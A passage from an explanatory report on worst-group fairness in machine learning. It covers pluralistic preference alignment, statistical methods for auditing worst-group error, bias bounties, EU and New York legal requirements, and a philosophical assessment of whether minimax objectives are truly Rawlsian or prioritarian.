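- **Comparing losses.** Ramesh and colleagues compare how well the model predicts each group's choices, which puts all groups in the same unit. But if a group's choices split 60/40, no model can get its log-loss below 0.67, whereas a 90/10 split allows 0.33. Minimax training may therefore concentrate on the group with the noisiest choices, as it did with noisy outcomes in the 90/10 example.
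- **Using ratings.** *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) converts people's ratings to rewards between 0 and 1. This fixes the scale by assuming that the top and bottom ratings mean the same to everyone.
- **Normalising by group.** Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, measure each reward against the past rewards of the same preference group. They report faster training and higher rewards than with the standard method. This treats a typical variation in reward as equally important in every group.
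- **Comparing each group with its own best result.** Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, divide the average utility a group could get from its best fixed mix of responses by what the group actually gets. They call this ratio distortion, and a value of 1 means that the group does as well as under its best fixed mix.

Brodkey and colleagues also let the system give different groups different responses. If half of all users have utilities of (1, 0) for two responses and the other half have (0, 1), every fixed mix of the responses gives an average utility of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

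The GLHF algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. After each comparison, it updates the mix and weight of every group that includes that user. With ten overlapping groups, it learns ten mixes rather than a separate mix for each of up to 1,024 combinations of groups.

With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

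where β measures how consistently people choose the response with higher utility. The bound is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. It grows without limit as choices become perfectly consistent, because they then contain no information about how strongly people feel. The proof also assumes utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone, so the problem of comparing people returns within each group.

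The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group in two experiments, both with perfectly consistent choices.

| Method | Coffees | Answers to a science question |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The coffee experiment used six overlapping groups and real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, but simulated the comparisons from those ratings. Both methods without group information left the worst-served group worse off than picking a coffee at random would have. In the other experiment, a language model playing 16 personas supplied all the ratings. The researchers also deliberately included groups with unusual preferences, so the gains may be smaller for groups chosen in advance.

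### Asking the user

An assistant that doesn't know a user's preferences can ask, but questions take the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* models a user with n yes/no preferences. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences differs from their cluster's with probability p. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is n − k − (number of wrong guesses).

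If the assistant maximises average utility and one cluster of users is much larger, its best policy is often to ask no questions and serve the majority's tastes. With more aversion to inequality, the assistant hedges by mixing the two clusters' tastes in its answer. As this aversion grows, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls to zero.

A small case with three preferences, equally large clusters and p = 0.1 shows why. A user whose remaining preferences are all guessed wrong has a utility of 0, regardless of how many questions they answered. If the assistant asks nothing, it can limit the share of users with a utility of 0 to 4.5%. Asking one question raises the share to 9%, two raise it to 18%, and three raise it to 100%. Under strict maximin, all four options are tied. The study breaks the tie by minimising the number of users with a utility of 0, as leximin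 would.

The study uses expected welfare, so it finds that the assistant never gains by choosing its answer at random. The average welfare of several answers can't exceed that of the best one. Siddique and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about random policies because they used the welfare of expectations.

The researchers also simulated questions using 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to identify each person's top two, and each question carried a penalty of 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions was four for average utility, nine with an inequality aversion of 5 and ten with an aversion of 10.

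This result depends on how the assistant guesses. It always filled in the most likely answers, whatever the welfare function. Asking all ten questions gives everyone a utility of 7. But an assistant that asked nothing and guessed that no sushi was in the person's top two would be wrong exactly twice for each person, giving everyone a utility of 8, which is better under any welfare function that rewards higher utility.

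## Auditing a claim that the worst-off are protected

A model trained with one of these objectives may still fail a particular group, so a regulator, customer or court may ask an outside examiner to check it. The evidence the examiner needs depends on what the developer claims.

| Claim | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| No group's error exceeds 0.3 | Test data with group labels |
| The worst group's error is as low as possible | The same, plus a benchmark: the lowest worst-group error that any model in the class could reach |
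| Welfare is above the floor | Test data, plus agreement on what each outcome is worth and how much priority the worse-off get |

A model can keep every group's risk below a limit without minimizing the worst-group risk, or the reverse. In the 90/10 example, a prediction of t = 0.54 keeps both groups' risks under 0.3, but t = 0.5 would lower the higher one. If the minority's values have a noise variance of 0.5, the lowest achievable worst-group risk is 0.56, so even the optimal model exceeds the limit of 0.3.

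### Why the highest observed error misleads

Suppose an examiner tests a model on 20 groups of 50 people, and the true error is 20% in every group. Each observed error has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The highest observed error will be about 31% on average, because the examiner is selecting the group whose sample happened to contain the most errors. In nearly half of such audits, at least one group has an observed error above 30%, so a model that meets a 30% limit in every group appears to break it.

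The same check also passes models that should fail. A group of 50 with a true error rate of 35% has an observed error rate of 30% or less about 28% of the time.

One partial remedy is to split the test data, using one half to find the group with the highest error and the other half to estimate that group's error. This estimate is too low on average if the wrong group was chosen, whereas the highest error observed across groups is too high on average. Reporting both gives a rough idea of the true worst-group error.

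For a guarantee, the examiner can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Cousins and colleagues use to limit the sampling error for each group. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over n people is more than ε from the true value is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To cover K groups at once with a total failure probability of δ, each group needs

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Auditing 20 groups with a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence takes about 8,400 people per group, or 168,000 in total if the groups don't overlap. The sample size depends heavily on what the examiner wants to show.

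| Goal for 20 groups at 95% confidence | People per group |
|---|---|
| Measure every error to within 2 points (Hoeffding) | 8,400 |
| The same, using a normal approximation with errors near 20% | 3,700 |
| Measure every error to within 5 points (Hoeffding) | 1,300 |
| Show that every error is below 30% when all are really 20% (80% chance of success) | About 500 |

Verifying that a model meets a limit by a wide margin therefore takes far fewer samples than estimating its performance precisely. Going from 20 groups to 200 raises the sample needed for a precise estimate only from 8,400 to about 11,200 people per group. Finding enough people in rare groups is harder. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs 840,000 people to include 8,400 of its members.

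These figures assume that the developer did not use the test data to train models or choose between them. If it did, the margin also has to allow for how flexible the class of models is.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Dividing the failure probability equally between groups is wasteful when they overlap, because the observed errors for women and for young women tend to be too high or too low together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this with the bootstrap:

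1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. Compare each group's error in the new sample with its error in the original data, scale the differences by group size, and record the largest.
3. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set every group's margin.

The examiner needs only the model's predictions on the test data, not access to its internals. With enough data, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, even for some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range.

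The method's margins behave like ordinary confidence intervals for groups above a chosen minimum share of the data, but widen much faster for smaller groups. With the minimum at 1%, a group with 0.25% of the data gets a margin 16 times as wide as a group with 1%, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would be only twice as wide. In small samples, the bounds can also hold less often than guaranteed. In one simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held at once in 81% of trials with 200 examples and 88% with 1,600.

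Cherian and Candès treat certifying a group as safe and flagging it as badly served as separate tasks. A false certificate is worse than a false flag, so they require that, with high probability, every certificate is correct. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are wrong.

One audit covered 6,781 defendants with COMPAS scores, grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. With a limit of 10% on wrong flags, it flagged nearly every group under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. For positive predictive value, the share of high-risk predictions that turn out to be right, it flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. With 90% confidence, this value was at least 1.87 points higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. A developer who could choose the measure after seeing these results could choose which groups appeared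 worst off.

Failing to flag a group does not certify that its error is below the limit. To certify one of 20 groups of 50 people as having an error below 30%, an exact binomial test allows at most six mistakes. If the group's true error is 20%, a result that low occurs only about 10% of the time. If the true error is 35%, an examiner would flag the group in fewer than one audit in five, even without correcting for the other 19 groups. Most groups of this size are therefore neither certified nor flagged.

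The bootstrap also fails when counts are small. If a model makes no mistakes on ten people, no resample contains a mistake, so the bootstrap interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 0%, whereas an exact 95% upper bound is 26%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian interval instead whenever any relevant count is in single digits.

### Sharing information between small groups

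Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than ten people.

Their method treats each group's observed rate as a noisy measurement and fits one regression to all 32 groups. The regression has a term for each race, age band and sex, one for each combination, and several for the group's average medical characteristics and outcomes. A penalty shrinks these terms towards zero. Without the penalty, each group's estimate equals its observed rate, and with a very large penalty every group gets the same estimate. Cross-validation picks a penalty in between by testing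 each candidate on data left out of the fit.

The resulting estimates were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull each group's estimate towards an overall average, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. The regression has the advantage of providing confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

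However, pulling estimates towards the average can hide the group the audit is meant to find. Suppose groups' true error rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Empirical Bayes lowers an observed error rate of 34% in a group of 50 people to 26%. With four errors in a group of six, it lowers the estimate from 67% to 24%. This adjustment is right for a typical small group, but it badly understates the error rate of one for which the model really does perform poorly. Shared estimates are therefore better for deciding where to collect more data than for certifying that a small group is protected.

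Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether group differences were larger than chance would produce. They detected no variation in false negative rates, but attributed this to small samples and did not treat it as evidence of equal performance.

### Proving that the worst group's error is nearly optimal

Test data may show that the worst group's error is 0.25, but not whether another model could have reached 0.20. To rule that out, the examiner needs a lower bound on the worst-group error that any model in the class could achieve.

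Any set of group weights λₖ that are non-negative and add up to 1 provides one. For the developer's model ĥ,

min_h Σ λₖRₖ(h) ≤ min_h maxₖ Rₖ(h) ≤ maxₖ Rₖ(ĥ).

The first inequality holds because, as in the training game, the minimax model's weighted risk can't exceed its highest group risk. If the two ends of the chain are close, the developer's model must be close to optimal.

In the 90/10 example, when the minority has weight w, the weighted risk reaches its minimum of w(1 − w) at t = w. The table applies this formula to the minimax model, whose worst-group risk is 0.25.

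| Weight on the minority | Lower bound | Gap to the model's worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

With equal weights both numbers are 0.25, which proves that no prediction does better for the worst-off group. A poor choice of weights gives a bound that is still valid but too low to be useful. The game that Diana and colleagues use for training also produces good weights if the developer rescales the regulator's weights to sum to 1 in each round and averages them over the rounds. The examiner then has to fit only one weighted model.

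Putting all the weight on one group gives the lowest risk that any model could give that group. With a noise variance of 2 in the minority, this lowest risk is 2, and the model with t = 1 reaches it, so the minority's high risk comes from noise rather than from too little weight on the group.

The certificate also works on test data. The examiner fits the weighted model to the test data and then, to allow for sampling error, subtracts a margin from that model's risk and adds a margin to the developer's worst observed error. With 8,400 people in each of 20 groups, each margin is 2 points, so an observed gap of 1 point proves that the developer's model is within 5 points of the best.

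The proof fails if the examiner can't find the lowest weighted risk exactly. Suppose the examiner's training run reaches a weighted error of 0.25, but a better search would reach 0.15. The examiner would report a gap of zero for a model with a worst-group error of 0.25, although a model with a worst-group error of 0.15 might exist. A poor search makes the developer's claim look stronger, and the examiner may well be using the same software that failed to find the developer a better model.

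The certificate therefore has the same limits as the training game's guarantee. It works for linear regression but not, in general, for yes/no error rates or neural networks. If a network can fit every example, the lower bound is zero, which is valid but uninformative.

Disproving an optimality claim is easier, because it takes only one model from the same class with a lower worst-group error, found by any method. The simpler alternatives recommended earlier, such as balanced training, are good candidates to try first.

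An auditor can also do a quick check by comparing the groups' errors. Diana and colleagues note that minimax models usually give at least two groups the same highest error, because otherwise a small change to the model could help the worst-off group at another group's expense. In their experiment on crime in US communities, three groups had nearly equal errors and white communities had a slightly lower one. If one group's error is far above the rest, either even the best model for that group alone does no better, or training has not reached the minimax value.

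### Checking a welfare floor

For a welfare claim, the examiner and developer have to agree on a benefit function, since changing the benefit values can change which group is worse off. They also have to agree on the exponent of the power mean. In the earlier loan example, the model approved 75% of group A and 22% of group B. The table gives the power mean of the two groups' average benefits.

| Benefit | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
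|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Correct decision | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If approval is the benefit, the model meets a floor of 0.4 at the first two exponents but not the third. It easily meets the floor at all three if the benefit is a correct decision.

The developer must also state whether the exponent applies to groups or individuals. When every individual benefit is 0 or 1, raising it to a positive power changes nothing. A floor on the average of bᵅ is then a floor on the approval rate or the accuracy, and it gives no one priority.

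Once these choices are fixed, the true malfare is straightforward to bound. Cousins and colleagues compute malfare from the lower ends of all the groups' intervals, then from the upper ends, and the true value lies between the two results. For two equally large groups with observed errors of 10% and 30%, margins of 2 percentage points and p = 2, malfare lies between 20.6% and 24.2%. The same method works for any measure that never falls when a group's risk rises.

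### Groups that hide harm

Results can look equal by race and by sex while people in some combinations of the two do badly, as in the earlier example with overlapping groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Such patterns also arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but violated them for combinations.

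Merging small groups can also hide a high error rate. Suppose a developer combines a group of 40 people with a 15% error rate and a group of ten with a 60% error rate, and calls the result "other". The merged group's error rate is 24%, so the developer can truthfully report that no listed group exceeds 30%.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a violation is as hard as a standard learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Their result also suggests a practical method, in which the examiner trains a second classifier to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If this classifier is clearly more accurate than always guessing the more common decision, its predictions identify a group that the model treats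 differently. In Kearns and colleagues' example, every prediction would be correct. To search for high error rates, the examiner can train the second classifier to predict the model's mistakes instead.

If such a search finds nothing, a badly served group may still exist. Kearns and colleagues' measure also multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 2.5-point gap for 20%. This weighting keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it fits poorly with a promise to protect the worst-off.

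No audit can include every possible group. Any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the group of people it misclassifies, so the auditor has to define groups by characteristics chosen before seeing the errors.

### Paying outsiders to find better models

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose rewarding outsiders who find groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies reward people who report security flaws. Each entrant submits a rule that identifies a group and a new model that does better for that group. Requiring a better model excludes groups for which nobody can make good predictions, such as people whose faces are covered in photographs.

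If held-out data confirm the improvement, the organiser uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else. If the group makes up a fraction μ of the population and its loss falls by Δ, average loss falls by μΔ. An adjustment to the method prevents later entries from undoing earlier groups' gains, apart from small estimation errors.

The organiser has to reuse the same held-out data for many entries, which allows entrants to overfit to it. To judge up to U entries reliably, with failure probability δ and a target improvement of ε in average loss, the paper's guarantee requires

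n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³.

For 1,000 entries, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5.5 million examples. A more elaborate method would reduce that number by a factor of about 4.5. Even so, a group making up less than 2.5% of the population could not qualify, because removing all its errors would not lower average loss enough.

A bounty of this kind can also miss a minimax failure, because entrants must identify groups from the model's inputs. In the 90/10 example, the inputs don't reveal who belongs to the minority and no other prediction lowers the average loss, so no entry could beat the ordinarily trained model, and the minority's risk would stay at 0.81. The bounty works best when the inputs reveal the groups and the original model was too rigid or badly trained.

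Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their bounty can't detect harm to groups missing from the data, or show that better inputs would help. But if many entrants fail to reduce a group's high error, that suggests the organisation should collect different data. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that companies that run their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings.

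### Missing labels and privacy

All of these checks are harder when group labels are incomplete. Suppose a group has 100 members in the test data, but the examiner can identify only 70 of them, and the model is wrong about 14 of those 70. The observed error is 20%. Depending on how many of the other 30 the model gets wrong, the group's true error could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, so the examiner cannot tell whether it is within a 30% limit.

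Guessing missing group labels can make a failing model pass. Suppose a model has an error rate of 40% on a minority that makes up 10% of the population, and 10% on everyone else. A method that infers membership from names identifies 80% of the minority but also includes 5% of the majority. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the model's error rate on the inferred group is 29%. The examiner can recover the true 40% by solving two equations, but only with reliable estimates of the 80% and 5% rates, which require some people's actual group labels.

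Privacy limits what the examiner can publish, because the error count for a group of six may reveal something about an identifiable person. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to published figures. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 people in an error count adds 5.7 percentage points of uncertainty to the error rate of a group of 50, but only 0.3 points for a group of 1,000. The uncertainty added for the group of 50 is as large as the sampling uncertainty in the example with 20 groups.

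Information about who receives help can also be sensitive, since receiving an anti-poverty benefit reveals that someone is poor, as Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) note in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. Under their private methods for allocating aid, each person learns only their own result, and the relative loss from the added noise disappears as the scale grows. An audit of the worst-off usually has to report on small groups, where that loss is highest.

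### Claims about leximin and unknown groups

An examiner can rarely verify an exact leximin claim, because a difference in the highest error too small to measure can change the targets for every lower rank. The examiner can check the highest error, or check whether the errors meet limits that the developer set in advance with room for sampling error. Neither check proves that the model is leximin-optimal.

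The examiner can test a claim based on DRO without group labels by averaging the loss over the worst-served fraction of the test data. But for yes/no errors, this average only restates overall accuracy, as explained earlier. To show that an ethnic group does much better than this average, the examiner needs to know who belongs to it.

The optimality certificate also works for DRO if the examiner weights individual examples instead of groups, using weights that the DRO method allows. It again requires an exact fit, and it would prove only that the model is near-optimal for the worst case over those weightings. That worst case may consist mostly of outliers.

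### What the law requires auditors to measure

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias and to document accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used. It doesn't limit the worst group's error or require a welfare figure.

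*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that legislators extended this permission to all AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended narrow limits and strong safeguards. Article 4a makes group labels easier to obtain but doesn't specify which figure to compute from them.

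Many systems will also not have to meet the high-risk duties for some time. Caroli gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems that affect fundamental rights and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone significantly changes them. Those intended for public authorities must comply from 31 December 2030.

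When New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, the rules required independent audits of automated hiring tools by sex, race and combinations of the two. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The lowest ratio resembles a worst-group figure, but it measures selection rather than error. An employer could also raise it by levelling down, that is, by selecting fewer people from the most-selected group.

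### What a developer must disclose

An examiner who wants to go beyond these legal requirements and test a claim about the worst-off needs the developer to disclose:

- the exact claim, including the error measure, any limit or floor, and the population it covers;
- the full list of groups and combinations, when the developer chose it, and which groups the developer merged or left out;
- the number of people and errors in every group, with confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once;
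- where the test data came from, and whether anyone used them for training or model selection;
- how many people have missing or inferred group labels, how accurate the inference is, and how much privacy noise the figures contain;
- the same group results for a well-tuned ordinary model and for the other alternatives the developer tried;
- for an optimality claim, the class of models, the group weights, the lowest weighted error, and whether the fit behind it was exact;
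- for a welfare claim, the value of each outcome, the exponent, whether it applies to individuals or groups, and the results for other reasonable choices;
- for a claim about unknown groups, the minimum group size and any examples that training discarded as outliers;
- whether the deployed system is a single model or a random mixture, with group errors for the version in use.

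## Judging whether an objective deserves to be called Rawlsian or prioritarian

A developer who discloses all of this may still describe the model as Rawlsian or prioritarian. Checking that claim requires comparing the objective with what Rawls and the prioritarians wrote, since test data can't settle it. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, call their work a "direct instantiation" of Rawls's theory of distributive justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to share out.

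### What the difference principle requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out Rawls's principles and their order. The table compares the difference principle with training that minimises the highest group error.

| | Difference principle | Minimax group error |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | A society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy | One model |
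| What it distributes | Primary goods, mainly income, wealth and the powers attached to positions | Prediction error |
| Who counts as worst off | The class with the poorest prospects | The group with the highest error |
| What takes priority over it | Equal basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity | Nothing |
| What it compares | Alternative economic systems | Models in the same class |

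Rawls starts with basic institutions because social cooperation depends on them and they shape people's whole lives. Neither is true of a film recommender. A risk score used by every court comes closer, but it is still only part of an institution, and the difference principle applies to the institutions taken together. A government might do more for the poor by using the most accurate tax-fraud model and spending the recovered money on them than by using a model with a lower error rate for poor taxpayers.

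*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that Rawls's principles offer limited guidance on a specific injustice to a specific community, such as one caused by a predictive policing tool, because he wrote about whole societies.

Lower error is also not a primary good, as the example of the correctly refused loan applicant showed. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes a closer translation of Rawls, based on the argument in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*. In its bank example, the aim is to maximise the marginalised group's financial position.

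The two approaches can favour opposite groups. In the Adult income data, errors were highest for men and, when the groups were divided more finely, for white men. Minimax training therefore prioritised them, although they were not the people with the poorest prospects.

The order of the principles matters too. Suppose a hiring tool has equally low errors for every group but marks down applicants who belong to a union. It would pass a minimax test but penalise people for exercising freedom of association. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) makes the general point that an automated decision system can satisfy a fairness condition and still be unjust because it violates a basic liberty. Rawls has a looser version of his theory for societies that can't yet sustain this order. It applies the difference principle to all social goods at once, but prediction error isn't one of those either.

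### What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Another defence of the label starts from Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or beliefs. Barsotti and Koçer (2022) argue in *MinMax fairness* that rational people in this position would choose maximin, since any of them might turn out to be disadvantaged.

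The economist John Harsanyi used the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached a different answer. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that rational people would maximise expected utility. If they assume an equal chance of being anyone, that means choosing the society with the highest average utility.

In the 90/10 example, a person behind Harsanyi's veil has a 90% chance of belonging to the majority. If squared loss measures the harm, the expected harm is 0.09 when the model predicts 0.1 and 0.25 when it predicts 0.5, so this veil supports ordinary training.

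Heidari and colleagues call their welfare measure Rawlsian, but the risk-averse person in their thought experiment maximises expected utility, as Harsanyi proposed, rather than following Rawls's maximin rule.

Harsanyi also attacked maximin directly. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight. Under maximin, you would have to take the New York job because the plane might crash, however small the risk, and for the same reason you could never cross a street.

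Harsanyi uses moral examples to criticize the difference principle. In one, a doctor has only enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi says the principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off but would gain only a few months. He objects most strongly to absolute priority, which lets a trivial gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to everyone else. He concedes that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would probably lead to the same conclusions in most everyday situations.

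### Rawls's reply

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor rule for choosing under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made sense under three conditions:

- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and people care relatively little about getting more than that.
- The other options could turn out in ways that nobody could accept.

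Rawls later said that the second and third matter most. The choice in the original position is also permanent, so someone who gambles and loses may spend a lifetime without religious freedom.

Few decisions about a model meet these conditions. Developers can estimate each group's error rate, and they can retrain a model that performs badly. A poor film recommendation does little harm. A missed cancer may meet the third condition, but a hospital still has estimates of how often cancers are missed. Even critics of the Rawlsian label accept that the analogy works better for laws and treaties on AI, which affect everyone and are hard to reverse.

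Because people behind Rawls's veil don't know probabilities, they also can't compare how often a model makes each kind of error. An insurer needs to know whether a model wrongly refuses a hundred valid claims for each invalid one it pays, or the reverse. Letting people behind the veil know the probabilities solves this problem but weakens the case for maximin.

The difference principle does not depend on the maximin rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the criterion for distributing goods and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and says that his reasons for the criterion are completely independent of the rule. Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago is therefore an objection only to the rule. Rawls adds that the criterion isn't meant for small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its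 students. This restriction answers the antibiotic example, but it also excludes many hospital and admissions models that developers might want to call Rawlsian.

In the encyclopedia's account, the maximin rule mainly supports Rawls's basic liberties and fair opportunity, and he needs other arguments to show that the difference principle should set the social minimum. One of his arguments against utilitarianism is that people must be able to accept a principle willingly even if they end up worst off under it, knowing what the principle is and why they fare badly. A similar argument might support minimax training, since the minority in the 90/10 example might not be able to willingly accept a risk of 0.81 so that the majority's stays at 0.01. This defence seems more promising than the veil because it doesn't require anyone to ignore known probabilities. But the majority would also have to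 accept that minimax raises its own risk to 0.25.

### Groups, classes and individuals

Rigobon points out that minimax over groups is only partly Rawlsian. It gives priority to the worst-off group, but within each group it minimises the average loss, as a utilitarian would. He considers minimax over individuals closer to the original position, where people don't know which group they belong to.

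The difference principle compares economic classes, and Shenoy and Martin describe it as a leximin comparison between representative members of those classes. In this respect, minimax over groups is closer to Rawls than minimax over individuals if the groups are economic classes.

Judging a system by individual outcomes can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose members of a mutual insurer pay 50 each for cover against a loss of 1,000. A member whose valid claim is wrongly refused loses 1,050, which is 50 more than they would have lost without insurance. If that person counts as the least advantaged, the difference principle would require abolishing the scheme. Comparing people's prospects before anyone makes a claim avoids this problem, because every member benefits from the protection.

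Prioritarianism is different because it concerns how well off each individual is, which a group average can hide. The table uses 1 minus a person's loss as their well-being and takes the square root to give priority to the worse off.

| Group | Individual losses | Average loss | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| B after a change | 0, 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.14 |

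Minimax over groups ranks A and B equally, while a prioritarian prefers the distribution in B. If B were the worst-off group, minimax would count the change in the last row as an improvement, because it lowers the group's average loss. A prioritarian would reject the change, because it reduces one person's well-being from 0.5 to 0.02. Malfare calculated from group risks has the same weakness, because it averages within each group before giving priority to the worse off.

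Using individual losses is not enough either, because a prioritarian cares how well someone's life is going, and the loss on one prediction is weak evidence of that. Suppose a rich person would have a well-being of 100 but loses 5 through a model's error, while a poor person would have 16 and loses 1. A sum of squared losses gives a small reduction in the rich person's loss five times as much weight as the same reduction for the poor person. A prioritarian objective that sums the square roots of well-being would instead give the poor person's gain about 2.5 times as much weight as the rich person's.

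The formula alone also can't show that an objective is prioritarian. The sum of √b across individuals, for example, is utilitarian if b is income and √b is the well-being a person gets from it, because the sum gives everyone's well-being equal weight. If b is already well-being, the same sum is prioritarian. Heidari and colleagues define their curved function as the utility that a person derives from a benefit, so by their description the measure is utilitarian.

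A single prediction is a noisy measure of how well a model serves someone. This is a good practical reason to use group averages, but it doesn't make the objective prioritarian.

### The case for minimax as Rawlsian fairness

Barsotti and Koçer offer the fullest defence of the label. They argue that computer scientists have many definitions of fairness and no compelling reason to choose one, much as political philosophers had many theories of justice before Rawls. Minimax gives computer scientists a principle that applies in every setting, and it avoids levelling down. The version Barsotti and Koçer propose also needs no group labels. Because it focuses on large, systematic errors, it could help people whose disadvantage nobody had thought to record.

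Barsotti and Koçer's argument against levelling down is sound and reflects Rawls's concern with how the worst-off fare in absolute terms, but their formal definition of fairness doesn't match it. They call a model fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. A model that performs equally badly for every subgroup meets this definition, so the definition is closer to the parity rules they reject than to Rawls.

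Their example has ten past borrowers. The original model wrongly predicts that one of them defaulted, with an error of 0.475. Doubling this person's weight in training reduces the error to 0.311 and corrects the prediction. They say that this helps the person without creating new vulnerabilities and, more generally, that their approach doesn't reduce other groups' utility. But they measure utility by the size of the error, which increases for seven of the other nine borrowers. The average error rises from 0.143 to 0.156, although all ten yes/no predictions are now right.

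The reweighted model isn't the minimax model either. The data include whether each person lives in a suburb and whether they had an education loan, both coded as 0 or 1. Subtracting the loan value from the suburb value, and treating negative results as 0 as the paper does, predicts all ten outcomes perfectly. Nobody has to lose anything for the worst-off person to gain, so this example can't show whether minimax is fair when people's interests conflict, as they do in the 90/10 example.

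Barsotti and Koçer are more cautious, saying that no fairness intervention can fix structural injustice but that their minimax method can at least keep a model from making it worse.

### Can a Rawlsian objective excuse inequality?

Some language technology researchers worry, conversely, that the Rawlsian standard permits too much inequality. A company might first build speech recognition for young, urban English speakers and argue that everyone will benefit once it extends the product to other groups, but it may never do so. One Danish system was trained on speakers aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities and worked badly for people outside that group. Testing on a representative sample of current users doesn't solve the problem, because people are less likely to become users if the product works badly for them.

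These critics want performance to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. They argue that badly served groups may drop out of the data, and that a large gap can mean the model relies on patterns that don't hold for everyone. They also think people judge a technology by how well it works for the best-served users, so those it serves worse become disillusioned.

However, the difference principle permits an inequality only if it works to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, so a promise of future benefits isn't enough. The critics themselves see little evidence that this inequality meets that condition. Their objection is therefore strongest against companies that cite Rawls loosely. Requiring equal performance also brings back the risk of levelling down.

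Relative position does sometimes matter. If a CV-screening tool improves a little for one group and a lot for another, the first group may get fewer jobs than before. But Rawls has a separate principle for competition over jobs, fair equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. A developer who adopts only the difference principle leaves out the part of Rawls's theory that addresses this case.

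### Borrowing the structure without the theory

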